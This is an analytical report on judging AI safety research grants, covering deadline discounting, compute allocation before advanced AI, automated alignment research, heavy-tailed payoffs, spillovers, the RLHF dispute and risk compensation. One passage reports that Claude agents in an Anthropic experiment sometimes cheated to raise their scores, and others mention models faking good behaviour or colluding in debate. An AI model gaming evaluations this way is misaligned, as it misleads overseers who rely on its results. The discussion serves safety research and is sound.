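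The table above gives a rough test for slow projects. At 20% a year, a 10-year project has to be worth 4.8 times as much as a 3-year project to be equally good. At 4.4% a year, it only has to be worth 1.4 times as much. Founding a research field could pass either test, but most attempts probably fail.

Training is worth more than its slow start suggests, because a trained researcher can keep producing results for years. Suppose a student trains for two years and then produces one useful result at the end of each of the next ten years. Even at 20% a year, an average of 2.3 of those results would arrive in time. If she started a one-year project immediately instead, she would have a 0.8 chance of producing one useful result in time, assuming she could do the project without training. This comparison overstates the value of training, though, because someone also has to pay her for ten years,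 and she might have entered the field without the grant.

### Safety research during the last stretch

Whether safety research can be hurried matters most if AI development speeds up near the end. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates.

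In his model, a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month and to delay no AI milestone by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which divides the risk by *e*^*S*. Without this research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, or about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That rate is 57 times the ceiling, so the lab needs *S* to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.

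If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, *S* would grow by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, counting the permitted delay. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive than that, the lab can't keep both promises by changing the order of the work.

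Gan also describes a plan that comes close to this limit. The lab does only safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

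Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense. He calculates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and treats those rules as a 12-month pause. If that judgement is badly wrong, so are the figures of 17.2 months and 8%. The model is more useful for showing what a funder would need to know than for its estimates.

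Gan's scenario also shows why a funder might regret saving everything for the end. A lab that multiplies the share of its computers working on safety by 20 learns only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. This is a version of Ord's point about work that has to happen in sequence. But three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18-month period, so a result that arrives a year in could still help with most of it.

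In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that a lab diverting computing power from customers to safety should divert more early on than later, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. This conclusion can fail if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough, as would happen if AI could do most of the research.

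### AI systems that do the research

The evidence on pace comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence. If the doubling continued for three years, the length of a typical grant, time horizons would double nine times, and a horizon of one working day would grow to about two years of full-time work.

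That extrapolation may be far too optimistic about real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. It finds that at an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models manage in practice, and 41 times longer for Google's models. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap would take only about 20 months to close. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend predicts, which could make the delay much longer.

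Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Within a year, newer models have improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

AI already seems to be speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic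 in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, a three-year safety project now has to keep up with what used to be six years of AI progress.

The same models can do some safety research. Anthropic tested them on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours summed across the agents, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The researcher in the earlier examples, at $250,000 a year, costs about $125 an hour.

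The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production, despite the high score. The Anthropic team also found that the agents sometimes cheated, raising their scores in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The team thinks automated research is already practical for problems with a score to optimise, and expects designing good tests to become the main bottleneck.

A later experiment had stronger results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents looked for training methods that would reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and giving the agents the human ideas at the start did not help. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who each had up to eight hours to develop one idea, while the agents could test theirs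 and try again. The people running the experiment had also chosen the tests in advance, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth measuring.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans still play a pivotal role when agents create new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more serious worry that AI agents may all make the same mistake, because they share training data and often the same underlying model. Many studies that agree could then persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. Human researchers share biases too, but the paper argues that errors in automated research would be harder to find. This problem matters much more for judging whether a new system would deceive its developers than for fixing a known fault that has a reliable test.

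AI agents may make a grant redundant by producing the same result before the funded team does. Suppose a three-year project has a 51% chance of producing its result in time, as before, and there is a 50% chance that AI agents will be able to do the same work two years from now, finish it in six months, and get funding for it. In that case, they will finish before the human team, and the grant will have added nothing. The grant is therefore worth 26% of the value of a result that arrives in time, instead of 51%.

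A one-year project loses less value. It has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and if agents can do the same work, it still helps if the deadline falls after the project finishes but before the agents do. Averaged over the cases where agents can and cannot do the work, the project is worth 51% as much as a result that arrives in time. Projects that agents will probably be unable to do in two years keep their full value, and designing a trustworthy test for deception may be one of them. Such a test could even become more valuable, because it would give automated researchers a better measure to optimise.

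## How should a portfolio be judged when a few projects produce most of the benefit?

A small share of projects usually produces most of a research portfolio's value. These heavy-tailed payoffs make it hard to judge a funder's skill from its record, because a good funder can go years without a major success and a poor one can look excellent because of a single lucky grant.

### How unequal the payoffs are

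Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight sets of data on what inventions and new companies had earned. In every set, the top tenth took a large share of the total:

| Data set | Number | Share of value in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| German inventions with German patents | 772 | 88% |
| US inventions with German patents | 222 | 81–85% |
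| Royalties on Harvard patents | 118 | 84% |
| Royalties on patents of six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% |
| Venture-backed start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| Technology companies after listing their shares | 110 | 62% |
| New drugs of the 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

The first two rows probably understate the inequality, because they include only patents that their owners thought worth renewing for the full term. If the many patents that owners let lapse were worth little, the top tenth of all patents would hold an even larger share.

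The return on the listed companies depended heavily on three of them. An investor who set aside $1,000 for each of the 110 companies in 1983 would have had about $535,000 at the end of 1995, slightly more than the $502,000 from a technology-heavy stock index. Adobe, Amgen and Concord Computing accounted for $208,000 of the $535,000. The holdings in the other 107 companies would have been worth $327,000, well below the $488,000 that the same money would have grown to in the index.

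Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI safety grants, but the formula in the first section gives a reason to expect a similar pattern. It multiplies the grant by five factors, from the amount of research a dollar buys to the fall in risk from an adopted result. If the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to be three times its typical value or a third of it, one project in 32 will be high on all five. Such projects are each worth 243 times the typical one and together account for 59% of the total value.

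Differences in the chance of success are not enough to explain the inequality. Scherer and colleagues used data on industrial research projects, which on average had a 57% chance of technical success, a 65% chance of then reaching the market and a 74% chance of then earning enough money. When they simulated projects whose chances varied around these averages but whose potential profits were equal, the top tenth earned only 24% of the total. Their fuller simulations suggest that the potential profits themselves are very unequal. By analogy, an AI safety funder may gain more from choosing important problems than from choosing projects that are likely to succeed.

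### What a review of 20 grants can find

If one grant in 100 is a great success, a review of 20 grants cannot measure the success rate accurately. It will find no great successes 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and if it finds one, the measured rate will be 5%, five times the true rate.

The error also affects the estimated return. In the earlier example, one in 100 grants of $1 million produces $300 million of benefit and the rest produce nothing. The true average is $3 of benefit per dollar, but an estimate based on 20 grants will be either zero or at least $15 per dollar.

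Even a review of 100 grants may not show which of two funders is better. A funder that succeeds with 1% of its grants will have no great successes in 100 grants 37% of the time. If another funder succeeds with 2%, then after 100 grants each, the worse funder will have at least as many successes as the better one 39% of the time. The better funder would need roughly 900 grants to have an 80% chance of enough successes that the worse one would match or beat its total less than 5% of the time.

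### Why averages settle slowly

When payoffs are heavy-tailed, the next project could be worth more than all the previous ones together. Heights don't vary this much, so no single person can change the average height of a large sample by much.

If one grant in 10 returned 10 times its cost, one in 100 returned 100 times, one in 1,000 returned 1,000 times, and so on without limit, each level of success would add 1 to the average return. A sample of 1,000 grants would typically include the first three levels and have an average return of about 3 times cost. For a million grants, the average would typically be about 6. The average would keep rising with sample size because larger samples include rarer and bigger successes.

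Statisticians describe such a tail by its slope, *a*. In a Pareto distribution, the number of projects worth at least *V* is proportional to *V*⁻ᵃ. The imaginary field has a slope of about 1, and a Pareto distribution with a slope of 1 or below has no finite average. Scherer and colleagues estimated slopes between 0.43 and 0.97 for the most valuable patents and companies, and found slopes above 1 only for drugs.

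The average payoff of most kinds of invention probably does exist, although those slopes, taken literally, mean that it doesn't. A lognormal distribution, which always has an average, fits most of the data better, as Scherer (1996) had also found in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*. Real payoffs also have limits. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) puts the largest venture capital returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the investment, and safety research can't remove more risk than there is.

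Even when an average exists, it can be nearly impossible to measure. If the best grant in the imaginary field could return no more than a million times its cost, the true average would be 6, but a review of 1,000 grants would still typically find about 3. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates how many observations are needed for an average as stable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. A Pareto distribution with a slope of 3 requires 543. One with a slope of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of results, requires over a billion times as many as the bell curve.

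Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that nobody should condemn a technology program for having many failures, and that even a large portfolio still carries a lot of risk. Both points seem right, but the first implies that the number of failures is weak evidence either for or against a funder, so an evaluator has to look for something else.

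### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Choosing projects by their estimated value introduces an error. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the ones that are too high are more likely to rank first. The project with the highest estimate will therefore tend to produce less value than estimated, even if the funder's estimates are right on average.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows how much a funder choosing among three projects will overestimate the one that looks best. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen project by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With 30 equally good projects, the average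 error rises to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for similar projects:

**corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average**, where **w = 1 / (1 + (e / s)²)**

Here *e* is the typical error of the estimate and *s* is the spread of true values among similar projects. For example, say similar projects return $2 per dollar on average, with a spread of $1:

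| Project | Estimate | Typical error | Weight *w* | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | $6.00 | $2.00 | 0.2 | $2.80 |
| Well-evidenced | $4.00 | $0.50 | 0.8 | $3.60 |

The correction reverses the ranking. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a choice among 15 well-evidenced options and 15 speculative ones. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the speculative estimates had four times the error. Choosing the highest raw estimate led to a speculative option 93% of the time, and that option was usually the wrong choice. Always choosing the well-evidenced option with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. With the correction, the choice between the two kinds was right 75% of the time.

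This example assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If they are heavy-tailed, the same correction can greatly undervalue a truly exceptional project. A funder can instead apply the correction to orders of magnitude. Suppose the typical project returns $1 per dollar, and both the true values and the errors have a spread of a factor of 10. The weight is then 0.5, so an estimate of $100 (two orders of magnitude above $1) falls to a median of $10. The average is still about $38, because the project might be far better than the median. Much of its corrected value therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which the funder can't measure well.

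The inputs *e* and *s* are also hard to know, because funders rarely learn the true value of what they fund. GiveWell makes a cruder adjustment in at least one case, multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. Published estimates for AI safety programs vary widely and have less data behind them, so they probably deserve small weights too. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a commenter from Coefficient Giving wrote that the funder has this problem too, and that it is one reason to divide money among several worldviews.

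### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued for what it called hits-based giving. It was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the possible success was big enough. On this view, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that is certain to prevent 500.

Open Philanthropy's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that people commonly credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Like DART, though, these are successes picked in hindsight. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this but replied that both donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before their gifts. That reduces the concern a little, but nobody has added up what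 all the donors on such a list spent and achieved.

A better argument is that philanthropists don't have to make a profit or satisfy voters, so they can fund good ideas that companies and governments avoid. If so, these grants should have high additionality. Open Philanthropy also advised caution about projects that would suit another funder, since that funder might be about to pay for them or might have turned them down for good reasons.

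Hits-based giving removes most of the usual checks on a funder. Open Philanthropy said that it did not require strong evidence, defer to experts, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. It expected outsiders to often see its best grants as poor decisions based on speculation. A careless funder's grants would look the same, and that funder could excuse every failure as a necessary risk in pursuing a future hit. *How many hits does hits based giving get* warns that with poor selection the approach could turn into "random giving", with average results for the field. The average can be quite high in a heavy-tailed field, so random giving is not necessarily bad, but it does not justify paying expert grantmakers.

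Even when most grants are expected to fail, a long enough run of failures can count against a funder, but only if the funder said in advance how likely each grant was to succeed. Suppose it claims a 10% chance for every grant. The chance of 29 independent failures in a row is then less than 5%, so a record like that would be good evidence that the claim was too optimistic. Similar evidence would take 299 failures in a row if the claimed chance were 1%, and nearly 3,000 if it were 0.1%.

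Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, is more cautious. It concedes that the organisation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. Staff also forecast the odds of success, track those forecasts, and don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like.

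The page lists hits, such as early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which later helped earn him a Nobel Prize. It also lists disappointments, including gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives. Neither list includes an AI safety grant. That is understandable, since an AI safety grant, unlike a malaria grant, may never have a visible outcome. But the published examples are therefore little evidence of how well the approach works in this field.

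### Telling a good funder from a lucky one

Venture capital has enough data to test for luck directly. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups. They scored each investment by how much the company raised in its next funding round compared with the current one, or as zero if there was no new round within three years. They then replaced every investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times.

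The real investors had no more big wins than the random portfolios. Even the best performers did no better than the luckiest random portfolios would be expected to do. The real investors had slightly fewer very bad results, but this difference depends on whether a company that raises no more money has really failed.

The study doesn't show that choosing is useless. The random portfolios contained only companies that some investor had already backed, so the comparison can't show whether screening out the other applicants helped. It also doesn't measure skill at picking the right industry or year. Money raised is a poor measure of value, and a few skilled investors could be hard to detect among thousands of others. But the study is good evidence that one spectacular investment is a poor guide to an investor's skill.

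An AI safety funder could run a similar test by comparing its grants with random draws from the proposals that passed its first screening. The main difficulty would be following up the rejected proposals and accounting for not having funded them. The funder would also have too few grants to compare rates of great successes, so it would have to compare more common outcomes, such as whether other researchers built on the work.

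Forecasts of milestones can provide evidence about a funder's judgment before any project has a great success. If a funder gives 200 milestones a 30% chance each, about 60 of them should happen. If only 20 happen, the funder is overconfident. A funder who gives every milestone the same 30% could pass this test without any skill, so the forecasts also have to be higher for the milestones that happen than for those that don't. Even a good record on milestones would not show whether the funder can recognise the rare project that matters most.

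When a project is a great success, records from the time of the grant can help separate the funder's judgement from luck. It counts in the funder's favour if the project worked for the reasons the funder wrote down, if the grant was unusually large for that funder, and if others had turned the project down. It counts against the funder if the project succeeded at something unrelated to the original plan, though a funder that backs talented people and gives them freedom could reasonably claim some credit for that.

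### Projects that fail together

All of these calculations treat grants as independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why this assumption matters, using an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

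Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Human feedback could also fail once AI systems are far more capable than the people judging them, and the other two methods could fail if abilities jump suddenly between model generations. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

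Some techniques complement each other. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking good behaviour but could fail if the two systems collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and has roughly the opposite strengths. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. They judge whether each weakness applies without estimating how likely it is, so a funder can use the analysis to find shared assumptions but not to calculate a correlation.

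The effect on a portfolio can be large. Suppose a portfolio has 20 alignment projects, each with a 10% chance of producing a method that works. In the second and third rows below, a project can work only if its underlying assumption is true. That assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is, the project has a 50% chance of working.

| Portfolio of 20 projects | Average number that work | Chance that at least one works |
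|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | 88% |
| Four separate assumptions, five projects each | 2 | 58% |
| One shared assumption | 2 | 20% |

With one shared assumption, the portfolio is about as diversified as two independent projects. If every working method added the same benefit, this correlation would not change the portfolio's expected value. But the first method that reliably prevents a catastrophe is probably worth much more than the tenth, so the correlated portfolio is worth less than one with independent projects.

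A weaker project can therefore be the better addition. Adding a 21st project that relies on the same assumption and has the same 10% chance of success would leave the chance of at least one success at 20%. Adding an unrelated project with only a 5% chance would raise it to 24%. Dung and Mai likewise argue that a less reliable technique often deserves more research support if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

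Projects can also share assumptions that aren't technical. Slow projects all fail if powerful AI arrives early, and grants chosen by the same few people can share those people's mistakes. Correlation also makes the results weaker evidence about the funder. If 20 projects that depend on one assumption all fail, the funder may have made one bad bet rather than 20. Likewise, several successes among them may reflect only one good bet.

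## Who else gains or loses from safety research?

A successful project can be worth much more or less than its funder expects because it also affects people who neither paid for it nor worked on it. Economists call these effects spillovers. For example, a safety method that OpenAI publishes may help Google make its models safer, but it may also help both companies sell more powerful models sooner.

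### Shared knowledge and lost customers

A company's research can help other companies that use similar technology, because they can learn from it. The company ignores this benefit to others, so it may do too little research. Its research can also take customers from companies that sell similar products. The company counts those customers as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer itself, so it may do too much research.

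Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close each pair of companies was in technology and in markets. For technology they compared the two companies' mix of patents across the patent office's classes, and for markets their mix of sales across industries. Both measures run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix).

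Suppose a carmaker has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, while a phone company has all its patents in batteries. Their closeness is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71, in technology but 0 in markets. The phone company's research should help the carmaker without taking any of its customers. For each company, the economists added up all other companies' accumulated research twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in markets. They then estimated how the two totals affected the company's market value, patents, productivity and own research.

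Rising demand can increase research and productivity across a whole field at once, which would look like a spillover. "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" avoids this problem by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to demand. It finds that other firms' gains from the knowledge outweighed rivals' losses of business, and that the social return on research was at least twice the private return.

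*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 companies to 1,985. It estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%. At those rates, an extra $1 million of research would add about $580,000 a year to the economy, while the company doing it would gain $140,000 a year, some of it at its rivals' expense. These figures are for listed American companies with patents and don't include harm to the public.

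Publicly funded research can have large spillovers too. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied Department of Energy grants to small companies, from the same program that Howell examined. Only some states add their own money to these grants, so some technologies get extra funding because of where the winners happen to be. According to the National Academies' *Appendix C*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's grant topics to patent classes to see where patenting increased.

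For every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more because of spillovers. About 1.8 of those three were in the United States, and many of the spillover patents were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants targeted. An evaluator who counted only the recipients' patents would miss three-quarters of the total. Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants could also understate the effect, since some of those applicants may have learned from the recipients.

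### Why companies do some safety research anyway

The same reasoning suggests that AI companies will do too little safety research by themselves. Suppose a testing method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but none of them would spend $10 million to save $4 million.

Rivalry can change this. If the first developer to have the method would also win $8 million of profit from its rivals, it would gain $12 million in all and pay for the method itself. But it would have a reason to keep the method secret, so society would get only the developer's own $4 million of savings. A grant to develop the method openly would produce $20 million of savings for the same cost, adding $16 million even though the method would have existed without the grant.

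*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these commercial incentives in more detail. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency is fined or loses reputation. The provider and the agencies can both reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider doesn't bear the losses from accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

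Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety data, and collects whatever the provider has not already supplied:

**firm's own data = max(0, *k* − *n*^ρ)**

Here *k* is the total the firm wants, *n* is the provider's data, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task. Suppose the firm wants 100 units and the provider's data is worth 30 to it, so the firm collects 70. If a grant raises the provider's contribution to 50, the firm collects only 50, which saves it money but leaves its chatbot exactly as safe as before. The grant would improve safety only if it raised the provider's contribution above 100. Tsoy does not discuss grants, but this follows from his formula. The offset is complete because he assumes that one kind of data can fully replace the other.

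Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. With five firms selling fairly similar goods (0.8 on his scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, his formulas imply that firms want 1.9 times the amount that would be most profitable for the industry. They may still invest too little for society, because his main measure of welfare includes consumers' gains from the products but not the harm that accidents do to them. More competitors also reduce each firm's profit, and with it the amount of safety data it wants.

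The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of what its work saves the firms. If it receives half of those savings through a subscription fee and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some safety training themselves.

These results apply to everyday failures such as toxic or unqualified answers. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. He also assumes that there is only one provider, so there is no race between leading AI developers, and that extra safety data never makes a model less useful.

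Competition can look much worse under other assumptions. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who need computing power for both safety work and performance, and finds that monopoly is good for safety while competition encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race where unsafe development was faster and paid more. Participants chose it more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, and chose it frequently even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. A laboratory game is weak evidence about what a company's board would do, but its incentives resemble those in a race between AI developers more closely than Tsoy's do.

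Models also give conflicting results on regulation. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they cover only the firms that adapt a model for particular uses. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs and omission of competition and bargaining.

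Companies probably have good reasons to pay for ordinary reliability, and much weaker reasons to prevent catastrophes. If an accident did $10 trillion of harm and wiped out a company worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear only a tenth of the loss. Grants for research on ordinary reliability are therefore more likely to pay for work that companies would have funded anyway.

### The dispute over human feedback

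Research that makes AI systems more reliable can also make them more profitable, which may speed up the development of dangerous ones. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano helped develop this training method at OpenAI as a first step toward supervising systems too capable for people to judge unaided. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

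Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends RLHF work by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems before they have tried the basic solutions, and that building a system teaches them more about its failures than speculation does. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also use the same techniques as RLHF.

He thinks the commercial effect was small because developers could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. The more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He adds that holding it back could have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. His wild guess is that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

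In the comments, Oliver Habryka objected that ChatGPT alone had an effect like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of this was due to RLHF. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. But Habryka was using a broad definition of AI investment, with a total of $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% on that basis. Their remaining disagreements were mostly about what would have happened otherwise:

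| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots without RLHF | Similar, if trained on good dialogues | Much worse and harder to control |
| Other developers | Would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially | Little sign of this among people without links to Christiano's work |
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Easy access to abilities that people had underestimated | RLHF |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

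The last row covers ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF would account for at least 4–8 weeks.

Christiano and Habryka both cited comparisons between models, but these do not show how soon another company would have developed RLHF. Christiano cited comparisons that showed only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without. But the model without RLHF had learned to imitate outputs that people rated highly, so it had also benefited from human feedback. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT and which he believed had not been trained with RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly.

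Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points, but a funder also has to use the same counterfactual for the harm and the benefits. A defender of the work can't assume that RLHF was inevitable when counting the harm and then take full credit for the benefits. If the early work brought RLHF forward by two years, it gave researchers two more years to study its failures and companies two more years to profit from it.

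The harm from bringing powerful AI a week closer also depends on why safety research grows. If it grows over time regardless of AI progress, the lost week is the last one before powerful AI, when the field is largest. If it grows in response to AI progress, speeding up AI in 2018 also brings later safety work forward, and the field loses only a week of work at its 2018 size. Christiano emphasises how little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018, so his argument relies on something like the second case. That case seems partly right, since ChatGPT drew attention to AI risk, but training people and building organisations still takes time.

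### When developers respond by taking more risk

A safety method can reduce risk by less than expected even if it works perfectly, because developers may respond by releasing more capable systems or using them more widely. Economists call this risk compensation. For small risks, the net effect is

**new risk / old risk = (1 − *s*) × (1 + *d*)**

where *s* is the fraction by which the method cuts the risk from a given amount of use, and *d* is the proportional increase in use, with more dangerous uses counting for more. The total risk falls only if *d* is less than *s* / (1 − *s*).

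Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method halves the danger of each use. If developers use the system as much as before, the risk falls to 1%. If they use it 50% more, the risk falls only to 1.5%. Doubling the use brings the risk back to 2%, and tripling it raises the risk to 3%, so the method has made a disaster more likely. If a method cuts the danger by 20%, a 25% increase in use is enough to cancel its effect.

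Developers can have reasons to respond that strongly. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, models a lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done a given amount of safety work. If *C* is capability and *S* is safety work, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*). The lab values a catastrophe at 0, life without AI at *k*, and a safe system at *C* + *k*. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

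**(*C* + *k*) × *e*^(−*C*/*S*)**

The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment if *S* is below *k*. If *k* is zero, the lab increases capability in exact proportion to safety work, so the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If *k* is positive, meaning that the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. The lab had held back because it had something to lose, and it goes ahead when the technology is safer.

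This result depends on the lab always having more to gain from greater capability. Suppose instead that *k* is 1 and that the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 3:

| Safety work *S* | Capability *C* the lab chooses | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes catastrophe more likely. When it doubles from 2 to 4, the lab deploys a more capable system, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. If the lab had kept the same system, the chance would have risen to 78%. Once the lab has no reason to deploy an even more capable system, more safety work makes survival more likely. Trammell gives flying as an example of the same pattern. If planes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were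 flying widely, further improvements made each flight much safer.

The size of the offset therefore depends on how much fear of accidents restrains developers. A commenter on Trammell's post argued that AI companies were not showing much restraint, so they had little to give up. Trammell tentatively agreed, but thought this could well change as systems became more dangerous. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. Trammell expects the offset to be partial in most cases, partly because people take time to respond, and risk is lower in the meantime.

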